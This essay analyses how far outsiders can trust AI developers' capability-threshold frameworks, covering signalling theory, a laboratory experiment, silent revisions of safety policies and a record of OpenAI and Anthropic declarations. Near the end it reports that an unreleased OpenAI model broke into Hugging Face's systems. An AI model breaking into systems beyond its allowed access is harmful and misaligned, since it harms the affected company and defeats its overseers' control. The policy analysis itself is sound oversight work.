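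Each generation of models is also usually more capable than the one before, so the right frequency of alarms keeps changing. Once a developer's model has crossed a threshold, most of its later flagship models will probably cross it too, and further alarms about the same threshold add little evidence. Observers could pool the verdicts of several developers to get a larger sample, but those developers define their thresholds differently. In practice, outsiders can hardly check whether a developer sounds alarms as often as it should, and a developer that would never sound one can look the same as one that follows its rule and has had no reason to.

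### Evidence in place of a promise

Arieli and Stewart, who study evidence as a substitute for commitment, consider a seller whose product is equally likely to be good or bad, and a buyer who wants to be 75% sure it is good. If the seller can run only one test, the seller's best test passes every good product and a third of the bad ones. If the seller might be hiding failed attempts, a pass on that test no longer convinces the buyer.

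The solution is a harder test. If the seller can run two tests on average, and the buyer doesn't know the actual number, the test should pass only 20% of bad products. If the average is ten, it should pass about 5%. In both cases, a third of bad products still end up with a pass after repeated attempts, and the buyer is again exactly 75% sure. The stricter alarm rule for a less credible developer works the same way. The sender accepts a less lenient standard because the receiver suspects that it will use whatever freedom it still has.

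Arieli and Stewart find that the sender can do as well as with full commitment, whereas private testing hurts the sender in the three-action example, because the two results rest on different assumptions about how receivers react to unexpected evidence. Arieli and Stewart initially let receivers stay suspicious even when the sender shows them a proof, which removes the sender's temptation to produce extra proofs. Dai and colleagues assume that receivers accept a proof, which seems more realistic for published test results. When Arieli and Stewart add a similar requirement, they get the same condition as Dai and colleagues for a sender who cares only about the receiver's action.

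Capability tests have a further weakness as a substitute for promises. A working exploit proves that a model can break into a system, and others can run it to check, but a failed attempt is only weak evidence that the model can't, because it might have succeeded with better tools or more time. Astra took 29 hours to produce its first working browser attack, so a trial that stopped after a day would have missed it. A developer that wants to reassure people has to rely mainly on failed attempts and convince them that it tried hard. Outside testers can help with that if they have enough time and access.

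### Reputation and the alarm that matters once

Companies that deal with the same people for years have another reason to keep their word. Arieli and Stewart note that, under some conditions, a sender that has no commitment power but wants to maintain a reputation can get at least close to the full-commitment payoff. Receivers then need some way to compare past messages with the truth. Lin and Liu mention research in which coarse feedback about the past substitutes for commitment, and other work in which receivers think the sender may be a type that always keeps its word.

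As a rough calculation, suppose the developer promises to declare every dangerous model, so observers leave it alone 60% of the time. Hiding one dangerous model lets the developer avoid one intervention. If observers find out, they never trust its silence again and intervene against every later model, which adds an average of 0.6 interventions per model. If they are certain to find out, the developer should keep its promise as long as it cares about at least two future models. If they have a one in four chance of finding out, it has to care about at least seven, and if they have a one in ten chance, at least seventeen.

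A strict promise to declare every dangerous model is easier to enforce, because a single undeclared dangerous model proves that the developer broke it. Under a rule that covers only 62.5% of dangerous models, the developer could claim that the model was among the other 37.5%. A vaguer definition of the threshold lets the developer make that claim more often.

Reputation works much less well for an alarm that may matter only once. The most dangerous model a developer builds may be worth far more to it than an ordinary one. If hiding that model is worth ten times as much, and observers would find out one time in four, the developer has to care about 67 future models for reputation to deter it. A developer that expected the model to give it a decisive lead might think it wouldn't need anyone's trust afterward. Observers might also discover the concealment only through the harm the alarm should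 have prevented.

Earlier alarms are some guide to what a developer would do, but a developer that planned to hide the most important crossing would have good reason to declare the less important ones. Silence is a worse way to build a reputation. Suppose observers think there is an 80% chance that the developer always declares dangerous models and a 20% chance that it never declares anything. If they never learn which models were dangerous, one silent verdict lowers their confidence in the developer from 80% to 71%, and a second lowers it to 59%, even if both models were safe. Their confidence is then below the 62.5% needed for silence to reassure them. An honest developer whose models stay below the threshold can therefore lose its credibility because it has had no dangerous model to declare.

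A developer does the most to restore its credibility by making a declaration that requires a sacrifice. OpenAI held back its largest planned training run when it made its August 2026 declaration, so observers have reason to trust it more than before. How much more is hard to say, because a delay of less than a month is a small sacrifice compared with a finding that might keep a model off the market for a year. Developers have several thresholds, often with more than one level each, so they have some opportunity to build a reputation through repeated declarations. That opportunity is weakest at the highest levels, where few developers have had to make a declaration.

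### Commitment in the laboratory

Fréchette and colleagues tested whether people behave as the models of partial commitment predict. They recruited 384 students at New York University and paired each sender with a receiver. A computer drew a ball from an urn with one red ball and two blue ones. The receiver earned $2 for guessing the color correctly, and the sender earned $2 whenever the receiver guessed red. Before the draw, the sender chose a public plan that set how often each color would lead to each message. The sender then saw the ball and could secretly change the plan for that color. The computer used the original plan with a probability of 20%, 80% or 100%, depending on the group, and both players knew that probability.

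Senders could lie about the color in half of the groups, while in the other half they could only tell the truth or send a blank message. Each student took part in one of the six versions and played 25 paid rounds, with a new partner each time. Fréchette and colleagues analyzed the last ten rounds, when the students had some experience. To measure how much information the senders gave, the researchers calculated how closely an ideal receiver's guesses would match the ball's color, on a scale from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect match).

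| Chance that the original plan holds | Senders can lie: predicted | Senders can lie: observed | Senders cannot lie: predicted | Senders cannot lie: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 0.00 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

When senders could lie, the minimum credibility in this game was 50%. As predicted, messages were useless at 20%, and 80% was about as good as 100%. Senders who could revise their plans mostly did. In the 80% group, the public plans scored 0.43 and the secret revisions 0.02. Receivers seemed to expect this, since they largely ignored the public plan when it had a 20% chance of holding and responded strongly when it was certain to hold.

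The experiment supports the basic mechanism, but it doesn't establish how credible any particular company is. The students knew the exact probability that a plan would hold, whereas observers of an AI developer have to guess it. The students also changed partners every round, so none of them could build a reputation. Each student acted individually, but a company's board, lawyers and staff may resist an override or reveal one, which would raise the company's credibility. On the other hand, its leaders have more at stake than the students' $2, which gives them a stronger motive to attempt an override.

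Some of the senders behaved under a binding plan as they would have without one, which Fréchette and colleagues call commitment blindness. When they could lie, they promised too little information, and when they couldn't, they revealed more than they needed to. A developer could make the same mistake by publishing a threshold without seeing that a stricter, more binding rule would serve its own interests. Observers who took the threshold's vague wording for bad faith would then be wrong.

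The theory predicts that when a plan is fully binding, it should make no difference whether senders can lie. But senders gave much more information when they could not lie (0.77 against 0.34), and the gap was even wider when commitment was weak. Fréchette and colleagues see this as a new argument for making it harder to misreport information. For capability thresholds, it suggests that checking a developer's test results could help observers more than binding the developer more tightly to its own rule. However, no test can prove that a model is safe as easily as a student with a red ball could prove that it was red.

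## Moving and redefining thresholds

A developer that finds its announced rule inconvenient can change it instead of breaking it. Anthropic and OpenAI both call their frameworks living documents, and each has rewritten its framework at least once. A revised rule may well be better than the old one, but observers can work out what the developer's silence now means only if they notice and understand the change.

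### Six kinds of change

Some revisions redefine a threshold by changing what counts as crossing it, whether or not they rename it. Others change only what the developer must do after a crossing.

| Change | What the developer alters | Effect on observers |
|---|---|---|
| Raising the level | How capable a model must be | Silence covers stronger models |
| Narrowing the definition | Which abilities or harms count | Silence covers dangerous models that fall outside the wording |
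| Replacing the test | The evidence behind the verdict | Silence may become harder to check |
| Turning a trigger into a checkpoint | A crossing leads to more testing instead of stronger safeguards | An alarm no longer guarantees protection |
| Loosening the duty | The safeguard, delay or pause that follows | An alarm is as informative as before but leads to less |
| Dropping a category | The whole threshold | Silence carries no information |

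In April 2025, OpenAI raised one of its thresholds for the Critical level. Under its 2023 framework, a model was Critical in autonomy if it could survive and copy itself in the outside world with little human help, get its own weights past existing security, or do AI research with no human help. The 2025 version replaces autonomy with a category called AI self-improvement, in which a model is Critical if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it speeds up research so much that a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running. Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, judges all of the old criteria to be well below a superhuman researcher, and calculates that, at the new pace, OpenAI would build three or four more generations before it could confirm that a model had met the speed criterion.

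On May 26, 2026, Anthropic revised its threshold for novel weapons, narrowing the role a model must play but broadening the range of harm that counts. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a model crossed the threshold if it significantly helped groups such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing to make weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. Now a model has to replace the scarce experts themselves, so that a well-funded team no longer needs one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists, but the harm only has to be comparable to that of COVID-19. Anthropic explained that the revision would "better track the threat model of concern", without mentioning the narrowing or the broadening. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Mowshowitz accepts that replacing experts is the main scenario but worries about considering only that one.

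Google DeepMind changed its threshold for automated AI research in September 2025. Its announcement described its definitions as "sharpened". Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, quotes both versions. The old one applied to a model that "can or has been used" to speed up AI progress substantially, for example to twice the rate of 2020–2024. The new one applies only to a model that has been used this way, and it replaces the numerical example with a comparison to unspecified "historical rates". An alarm under the new wording can therefore come only after the speed-up has begun.

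Until October 2024, Anthropic used tests that it set in advance with its board's approval. Since then, it has had to argue from all the evidence that a model is far enough from each threshold, because it found that fixed tests could miss new risks or be too strict. It also dropped the requirements to spend 1% of computing power on drawing out a model's abilities and to keep a sixfold safety buffer. xAI went further in June 2026, when it dropped its promise to deploy a model only if the model's dishonesty rate on MASK, an honesty benchmark, was below 50%. It replaced that limit with general criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable, and published no explanation. An outsider with access to a model could have checked its MASK score, but nobody outside xAI can redo the company's judgment about acceptable risk.

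In October 2024, Anthropic also changed autonomous replication from a trigger to a checkpoint. Its first policy required stronger safeguards for a model that could replicate itself and adapt without human help. According to the changelog in version 3.4 of the policy, this ability now leads to further testing and faster preparation of safeguards. Anthropic had come to think that the ability, at the level it first chose, didn't justify the stronger safeguards. OpenAI made a similar change in April 2025, when it moved autonomous replication to a list of research topics without thresholds.

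On May 14, 2025, Anthropic loosened the standard for protecting model weights from theft in ASL-3, its set of safeguards for models that could help make known biological and chemical weapons. The standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. Anthropic extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state, then activated ASL-3 later that month. It argued that the main danger was large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak (a way around the model's safeguards) was more likely to cause this than theft by one of a few employees. In 2026, Meta changed the consequence of a High rating from "do not release" to "deploy with mitigations", and listed the change in its changelog.

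OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework on April 15, 2025. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI limited the framework to risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. It said it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behavior, limits on political use and investigations of misuse. Mowshowitz objects that very strong persuasion may be impossible to reverse in practice, because the people persuaded would not want to reverse it. OpenAI no longer has a persuasion threshold to report on, so observers can't infer anything about its models' persuasive abilities from its silence.

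### The dropped pause commitment

Anthropic weakened its best-known commitment in two steps. In 2023 it promised to pause scaling or delay releases whenever it couldn't meet the safety procedures its models required. In October 2024 it promised instead to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" if it needed the ASL-3 safeguards and couldn't put them in place immediately. Zhu found no mention of that change in Anthropic's account of the revision. Anthropic still promised to pause training if a model in progress became capable enough to need ASL-3 security that wasn't ready. It dropped that promise on February 24, 2026, and this time explained the decision at length.

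Anthropic (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy: Version 3.0*, gave three reasons for revising its policy. Its thresholds had turned out to be much more ambiguous than it expected, the political climate had turned against regulation, and the safeguards for higher levels might be impossible for one company to achieve. It cited a RAND report that called security against the most capable states "currently not possible". Anthropic wrote that it could have defined the higher safeguards to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's intent.

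Anthropic now promises to delay development if it has a clear lead, or if every competitor with a similarly capable model can make a strong argument for safety and Anthropic cannot match them. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), written for the research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund describe this as a change of baseline. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and lower them if competitors did not have similar ones, but now it starts from weaker safeguards and adds to them if competitors do the same or if it is clearly ahead.

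Anthropic's original 2023 policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version broadened this exception to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the risk and press the US government to act. In April 2025, OpenAI added a similar clause about rivals' releases, which also requires it to confirm first that the risks have changed. Google DeepMind began to allow such comparisons with competitors in September 2025.

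The power to revise a policy is a broader escape clause than any of these. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with a say in who sits on the board. Anthropic must publish a new version by the day it takes effect, but doesn't have to give outsiders advance notice. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic could always revise the policy, but concedes that people could easily get the impression that the company was, in his words, "binding ourselves to the mast".

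Anthropic's staff had encouraged that impression. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects their statements. Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger told a critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, recalled employees saying on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company. Drake Thomas, another employee, agreed after the rewrite that staff had made the commitments sound much more ironclad than they were, and called this poor judgment.

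How much information observers lost depends on what they had believed. Williams and Freund already thought a pause was unlikely, and a prediction market on whether the policy would ever force one stood near 0% by April 2026. People with those expectations had little reason to trust the old promise, so they lost little information when it was removed. Those who had taken it literally lost more, because they had treated continued development as a sign that Anthropic's safeguards were keeping pace. Chris Painter of METR warned separately that without sharp thresholds, danger could grow gradually and never set off an alarm.

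### How much change goes unannounced

A silent revision is a material change to a published commitment that the developer does not identify in its account of the revision. To measure how common they are, Zhu gathered 43 framework files from twelve developers, along with nine companion documents and every changelog, announcement or marked-up comparison the developers had published. Seven of the developers had released at least two versions. Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions.

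Zhu counted a change as material if it altered a commitment's scope, trigger, strength or consequence, who was responsible for it, or what the developer would disclose. Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the developer's account would learn of the change. Some accounts mentioned the general subject but not how the commitment had changed. For example, when Microsoft went from reviewing its framework every six months to at least every twelve months, its changelog mentioned "adjusting the update cadence". Such cases count as silent in the strict rate but not the lenient one.

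Eight of the twelve pairs came with some account, and those eight contained 392 material changes. The strict rate was 64% and the lenient rate was 30%. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions, so Zhu could not calculate a rate for them.

| Revision | Material changes | Silent, strict | Silent, lenient | Weakened or removed, among changes to existing commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
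| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 56% | 15% | 82% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 67% | 31% | 93% |
| OpenAI, Beta to 2 | 42 | 57% | 24% | 94% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 75% | 41% | 74% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 48% | 11% | 38% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 67% | 42% | 46% |
| Microsoft, first version to 2026 | 21 | 86% | 62% | 69% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 71% | 25% | 73% |

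Changes to triggers and thresholds had a strict rate of 60% but a lenient rate of 18%. Developers usually mentioned that they had changed a trigger or threshold, but often didn't explain how. Some silent changes could matter a good deal. Under a footnote in OpenAI's 2025 framework, smaller or fine-tuned versions of a model below the High level will ordinarily need no extra safety measures. The framework also dropped a promise to keep giving outside researchers and governments access for testing. None of the twelve items in its changelog mentions either change.

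Across all twelve pairs, 75% of the material changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them somewhere less binding. If the 173 new commitments are included and all counted as strengthenings, weakenings make up 48% of all the changes. Counting them this way is probably too generous, since a new promise to publish a report may not make up for a lost promise to pause, but the result suggests that the frameworks changed in character more than they shrank.

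Under the strict reading, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings, and the share was higher for weakenings in seven of the eight pairs. Under the lenient reading, the figures were nearly the same, at 33% and 30%. Developers hid weakenings about as rarely as strengthenings, but described the weakenings more vaguely. Zhu doesn't infer bad intent, and notes that changelog writers may be keen on the measures they have just introduced.

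The study's main weakness is that language models did most of the coding. A Claude model made the first pass, and Zhu, who had designed the rules, settled disputed cases. Other Claude models checked the results, but no second person did. On whether a change had been silent, two of those models' agreement with the final codes fell below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. The lenient rate fell from 53% to 30% when Zhu re-examined disputed cases, while the strict rate moved only from 67% to 64%. The finding that most changes are not clearly announced therefore looks fairly solid, but the share that goes completely unmentioned is much less certain.

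A reader can find every change by comparing two versions line by line, provided both are still available. In nine cases, however, developers replaced a file without changing its version label, twice with material changes. Anthropic has published redlines, which mark every edit, for five of its revisions, but not for the February 2026 rewrite. Anthropic described one redlined revision, from version 3.0 to 3.1, as making no significant change to the policy's substance, but Zhu found five material changes, four of which weakened the policy. The redline marked all five, but in its written summaries Anthropic omitted or unclearly described two.

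Zhu proposes that developers list every material change in a revision and its direction, in a form that readers can check against the text. Existing laws on revisions require explanations, but a developer can explain a revision well without listing everything it changed. A full list would take little work, because the staff who draft a revision could write it as they go.

### What suspicion does to silence

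Observers may suspect a silent revision even when they find none. In the earlier example, capability was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and observers intervened when its expected value was above 0.4. A developer with a trusted alarm could then set its threshold at 0.8.

Suppose observers think there is a 10% chance that the developer has switched the alarm off, for instance by redefining the threshold so that no model will cross it. A working alarm is silent 80% of the time, and the model's average capability in those cases is 0.4. A disconnected alarm is always silent, so the average is 0.5. When observers hear nothing, they expect a capability of (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1), or about 0.41, so they intervene. Even a much smaller suspicion would have this effect, because with a threshold of 0.8, silence from a working alarm already puts expected capability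 at 0.4, the highest level at which observers don't intervene.

The developer can make its silence reassuring again by lowering the threshold to about 0.77. In general, if s is the suspicion and c the threshold, silence reassures observers only if (1 − s)(0.4c − c²/2) is at least 0.1s. The expression 0.4c − c²/2 reaches its maximum of 0.08 when c is 0.4, so no threshold makes silence reassuring once s is above 0.08/0.18, or about 44%.

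| Suspicion that the alarm is off | Highest threshold at which silence reassures |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 |
| 10% | 0.77 |
| 20% | 0.73 |
| 30% | 0.67 |
| 40% | 0.56 |
| 44.4% | 0.40 |
| 50% | None |

The more suspicion a developer already faces, the more any further suspicion lowers the highest workable threshold. An increase from zero to 10% lowers it by 0.03, while an increase from 30% to 40% lowers it by 0.11. A developer that has already revised its framework several times may therefore lose much more from the next vague revision than it did from the first.

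If the developer openly raised the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9, observers would expect 0.45 after silence and intervene, so the developer would gain nothing. If they didn't notice the change, they would still expect 0.4 and leave alone every model up to 0.9. A self-interested developer therefore has a reason to raise its threshold only if it can do so quietly. Once observers understand this, they will suspect quiet changes even from a developer that has made none, and publishing a complete list of revisions is one of the few ways such a developer can show that it has made none.

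### Whether to keep a rule that now looks wrong

Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained the temptation to revise commitments in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). Suppose a government wants nobody to live on a flood plain, so it announces that it will never build dams there. Once people have built houses, dams are worth the cost, and the government builds them. People foresee this and build there anyway. Economists call such a plan time-inconsistent, because the government will want to abandon it later even if nothing unexpected happens. Capability thresholds have the same problem. A developer gains trust by promising in its policy to take on a burdensome duty that may be years away. By the time a model reaches the threshold, the developer has already benefited from that trust, and only the burden of carrying out the duty remains.

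Unlike the government in that example, which learns nothing new between its promise and its decision, AI developers learn a great deal after making a commitment, so their revisions can also be honest corrections. Anthropic's first policy required tests every three months, and in 2024 Anthropic found that this schedule pushed its teams to test often instead of testing well. Thomas argues that nobody could sensibly specify sharp thresholds years in advance. According to Mowshowitz, Karnofsky thinks companies know too little to choose binding commitments wisely and will regret some of them.

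Whether a developer should be free to revise its thresholds depends on how often they are badly defined and how often the developer would abuse that freedom. In an invented example, models cross a threshold ten times, but four of the crossings are harmless because the developer defined the threshold badly. As before, acting needlessly against a safe model counts as a loss of 1, and ignoring a dangerous one counts as a loss of 4. A fixed rule leads to four needless interventions, for a total loss of 4. A developer that can revise the threshold will avoid those four, but may also use revision to avoid acting on some of the six dangerous crossings, at a loss of 4 each. Freedom to revise is then better only if the developer abuses it in fewer than one in six dangerous cases. If eight of the ten crossings were harmless, freedom would be better unless the developer abused it in both dangerous cases.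 The case for revision is therefore strongest for early thresholds, when definitions are worst, and gets weaker as they improve.

Economists have also looked for arrangements between a fixed rule and complete freedom. In *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (2006), Manuel Amador, Iván Werning and George-Marios Angeletos studied people who want to save but know they will be tempted to spend, and who may also have good reasons to spend that nobody else can verify. They found that, under fairly general conditions, the best arrangement is to require a minimum amount of saving and let people choose freely above it. Anthropic's promise to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 works like such a minimum, while its plans for higher levels are mostly public goals that it can change. But Anthropic had already met this minimum when it made the promise, so the promise does little to ensure stronger protection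 for more dangerous models.

Williams and Freund think Anthropic had three options in February 2026. It could keep the pause commitment and pause, keep it and use the escape clause, or drop it and explain why. They prefer the last, because a company relying on the escape clause would be tempted to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. They were critical at first, but came to value the regular Risk Reports that Anthropic introduced at the same time. Their argument is persuasive if a pause was never going to happen. But by the same reasoning, a developer could escape any promise by first convincing people that it won't keep it.

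Habryka thinks that the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that people should still hold the company to account for breaking a promise. Mowshowitz agrees, and adds that public anger was the only thing enforcing the policy. Developers would lose little by promising too much if observers forgave every well-explained reversal, but they would have less reason to admit mistakes if observers treated a corrected mistake as harshly as a hidden violation. It would be sensible for observers to trust a developer somewhat less after any reversal, and much less after one it concealed.

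By August 2026, Mowshowitz no longer expected companies to take their thresholds literally. He expected developers to find a way to ignore a threshold if crossing it looked harmless, and to act on an obviously dangerous model even if it fell short of the wording. A developer's silence would then depend more on its own judgment of the danger than on its published definitions. This could be an improvement if the judgment is good, but outsiders would have no text to check it against. Mowshowitz would still like companies to honor thresholds that seem wrong, because people rushing to release a model are good at finding reasons why a rule shouldn't apply. Rules must sometimes be loosened, or nobody could risk adopting strict ones, but the bar for loosening them should be highest when a model is about to cross a threshold.

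### Telling learning from evasion

A feature of a revision is evidence of evasion if it is more likely when a developer is being evasive than when it has learned something. Timing is the most obvious candidate, since an evasive developer needs to change the threshold before its model crosses it. The timing of the insider exclusion looks suspicious for this reason. But developers also learn most about a threshold when a model gets close to it, as Anthropic did when its models reached the "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Frequent revisions make timing even weaker evidence. Anthropic put five versions of its policy into effect between February 24 and July 8, 2026, so every day in that period was within 22 days of a revision.

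Whether a single change loosens or tightens a commitment is weak evidence of the developer's motive, but the pattern over a long series of changes is stronger evidence. If a developer's first definitions were honest guesses, some should turn out too strict and others too lax. A developer that corrects only the strict ones is probably responding to the burden they impose. By this measure, Google DeepMind's most recent revision looks more like learning than Anthropic's rewrite does, because 38% of DeepMind's changes to existing commitments weakened them, compared with 93% of Anthropic's. But developers might also have begun with unusually strict rules because they knew so little, in which case honest learning would mostly loosen them.

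Advance notice is harder to fake. If a looser rule applied only to models whose training began after its publication, it could not exempt a model that was about to cross the threshold. The developer would be choosing the rule for future models, much as it did when it first made the promise. Tighter rules could still take effect at once. None of the revisions described here followed this pattern. Thomas recalls that staff were discussing something like the 2026 rewrite as early as January 2025, so Anthropic could have given outsiders months of warning. A developer that discovered a serious flaw in a threshold would have to keep using it for one more model, which is a real but usually limited drawback.

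The most useful test may be whether the developer still reports the result under the old rule. If so, observers get the alarm they were promised and can judge whether the new definition is better. When Anthropic replaced its first policy, it disclosed where it had fallen short of the old one. For example, it had finished a round of evaluations three days late and had not designed the tests in one area to show the required safety buffer. The new policy relaxed both requirements, which might have looked like evasion if Anthropic had not disclosed the lapses.

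OpenAI faced a more serious version of this test in August 2026. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on August 18 that the company was rewriting its framework after Astra had come close to the Critical level in cybersecurity. The timing was very suspicious, but two weeks later OpenAI declared that Astra met the threshold under the existing framework, so observers still got the alarm. The new framework could still change what OpenAI has to do the next time a model reaches that level.

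## The cost of declaring a threshold crossed

A developer that declares a threshold crossed has to pay for the measures it committed to, which may include building safeguards, delaying a release or stopping a training run. It therefore has a reason to stay silent even when its test results are clear and no outsider would intervene. A weather service does not have this reason to withhold a hurricane warning, because it does not pay to evacuate the coast.

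### Why a heavier duty can silence the alarm

Suppose a developer knows that its model has crossed a threshold and cares only about its own costs. It will declare the crossing if the cost of the duty, D, is less than q × L, where q is the probability that outsiders would discover an undeclared crossing and L is what the developer would lose if they did. D includes only the costs the developer could avoid by staying silent. For example, OpenAI promises to start work on safeguards once a model looks likely to cross a threshold, before any formal verdict. By the time of the verdict, it has already spent part of the money for safeguards, so D excludes that part.

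Suppose L is $500 million. If the duty costs $100 million, the developer declares when the chance of discovery is above 20%. If the duty costs $300 million, the chance has to be above 60%, and if it costs more than $500 million, the developer never declares. The table assumes that the chance of discovery varies from model to model, with every value from 0% to 100% equally likely. It also assumes, as in the earlier example, that 40% of models are dangerous and the developer raises no false alarms.

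| Cost of the duty | Chance of discovery needed for a declaration | Declaration rate | Chance of danger after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 10% | 90% | 6% |
| $100 million | 20% | 80% | 12% |
| $187.5 million | 37.5% | 62.5% | 20% |
| $300 million | 60% | 40% | 29% |
| $500 million | 100% | 0% | 40% |

Observers who tolerate a 20% chance of danger can rely on silence only if the duty costs $187.5 million or less.

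A heavier duty protects people better when the developer takes it on, but the developer takes it on less often. If protection is proportional to spending, a $100 million duty buys an average of $80 million of protection per dangerous model, because the developer declares 80% of them. A $400 million duty buys the same average, because the developer declares only 20%. The best duty in this example costs $250 million, and it would be lighter if each extra dollar bought less safety than the one before. Anyone who wants heavy duties also needs to make silence riskier for the developer. If L doubled to $1 billion, for example, a $200 million duty would produce the same 80% declaration rate that a $100 million duty did before.

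The figures only illustrate the direction of the effect. Real developers can't know this precisely how likely they are to be found out, and a developer that cares about the harm its model could do has another reason to declare a threshold crossed.

### Anthropic's argument and the reply

According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic justified rewriting its policy in February 2026 partly on the grounds that it had an incentive not to declare the higher thresholds crossed, because reaching them would have triggered very expensive safeguards or even a pause. The public could then have got a misleading picture of the risk.

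The argument is convenient for Anthropic because it favors lighter duties, but by making it Anthropic also admits something against its own interest. If Anthropic had a strong reason not to declare its higher thresholds crossed, observers should have put less trust in its silence about them before the rewrite. The lower threshold for biological and chemical weapons was different because Anthropic found that it could put the ASL-3 safeguards in place alone and at reasonable cost, and it did so while still unsure whether its models needed them.

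The duties that now follow from declaring a threshold crossed are mostly light. If a model crosses the threshold for sabotage, Anthropic plans to describe the model's abilities and tendencies, its monitoring, and the overall risk in the Risk Reports it already publishes. Hiding the crossing would therefore spare Anthropic very little work.

Williams and Freund point out that a light duty gives up the credible signal a pause would have sent that Anthropic took the risks seriously. A pause might also have pushed governments and other companies to act together. Williams and Freund don't expect the same reaction to a Risk Report that calls the risk unacceptably high and still justifies deployment. A developer that only half believes in a danger might publish a worrying report but probably wouldn't stop training.

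If declaring a threshold crossed commits a developer to little, the developer has less reason to stay silent, so its silence is more informative. Heavier duties make an alarm more convincing, because the developer raises it despite the harm to itself. A government deciding whether to investigate a model whose developer has declared no crossing would benefit from light duties. A government trying to persuade a legislature to restrict every developer might prefer a rare alarm that had clearly hurt the company raising it. A developer could serve both purposes by announcing a possible crossing early, when this commits it to little, and taking on heavier duties as the evidence grows. OpenAI did something like this with Astra.

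### The record of declarations

OpenAI first rated a product High for biological risk when it released ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can act for its user on the web, as Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI wrote that it did "not have definitive evidence" that the product could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but was taking a precautionary approach. It used almost the same words for GPT-5 the next month. The table lists the main declarations by OpenAI and Anthropic from May 2025 to December 2026. Later models often keep a predecessor's rating, so the table mostly covers first declarations and changes.

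| Date | Model | Threshold | Wording or reason | Kind | Main measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 | Known chemical and biological weapons | No strong argument that the risk was low | Precautionary | ASL-3 content filters and security |
| July 17, 2025 | OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent | High, biology | No "definitive evidence" | Precautionary | Safeguards for the High level |
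| August 2025 | OpenAI's GPT-5 (reasoning version) | High, biology | No "definitive evidence" | Precautionary | Safeguards for the High level |
| February 2026 | OpenAI's first model at this level | High, cybersecurity | "Treated as" High | Unclear | Stronger cyber safeguards |
| August 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna (new versions) | High, cybersecurity and biology | "Treating" them as High | Unclear | Safeguards for the High level |
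| August 7, 2026 | OpenAI's Astra | Critical, cybersecurity | "Cannot rule out" | Precautionary | Some work paused, stricter security, more monitoring |
| September 1, 2026 | OpenAI's Astra | Critical, cybersecurity | "Meets" the threshold | Finding | Restricted access to the strongest cyber abilities |
| September 3, 2026 | OpenAI's Astra | High, biology | "Precautionarily treated as High" | Precautionary | High safeguards kept |
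| November 2026 | Anthropic's models | Automated research | Expected acceleration | Finding, based on a forecast | Plans for security research, full logging and outside review |

Only Astra's Critical rating is a finding based on what an existing model could do. Anthropic's November declaration was based on what the company expected from future models. Most of the other declarations are precautionary. Bengio and colleagues describe the same practice in 2025, when multiple companies added safeguards because tests could not rule out that new models would help novices make biological weapons.

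Google DeepMind's alert thresholds do not fit these columns well, because reporting that a model has passed one falls between staying silent and declaring a capability threshold crossed.

Developers made most of these declarations at levels where they already had safeguards or could build them without stopping work, which is consistent with the incentive against declaring. But this is weak evidence, because models would reach lower levels first even without that incentive. Astra is a better test, because OpenAI had committed to halting development at the Critical level.

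### Astra from first warning to release

Astra's story overlaps with an unrelated security incident. In the summer of 2026, a different unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI immediately paused work in its research clusters that let frontier models run code or use tools to reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited and secure way to run code, then decided case by case what else could resume.

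OpenAI was already slowing down before it raised any alarm about Astra. Members of its technical staff said so at the Black Hat security conference in the first week of August, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). One of them, Michael Dalton, said the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security".

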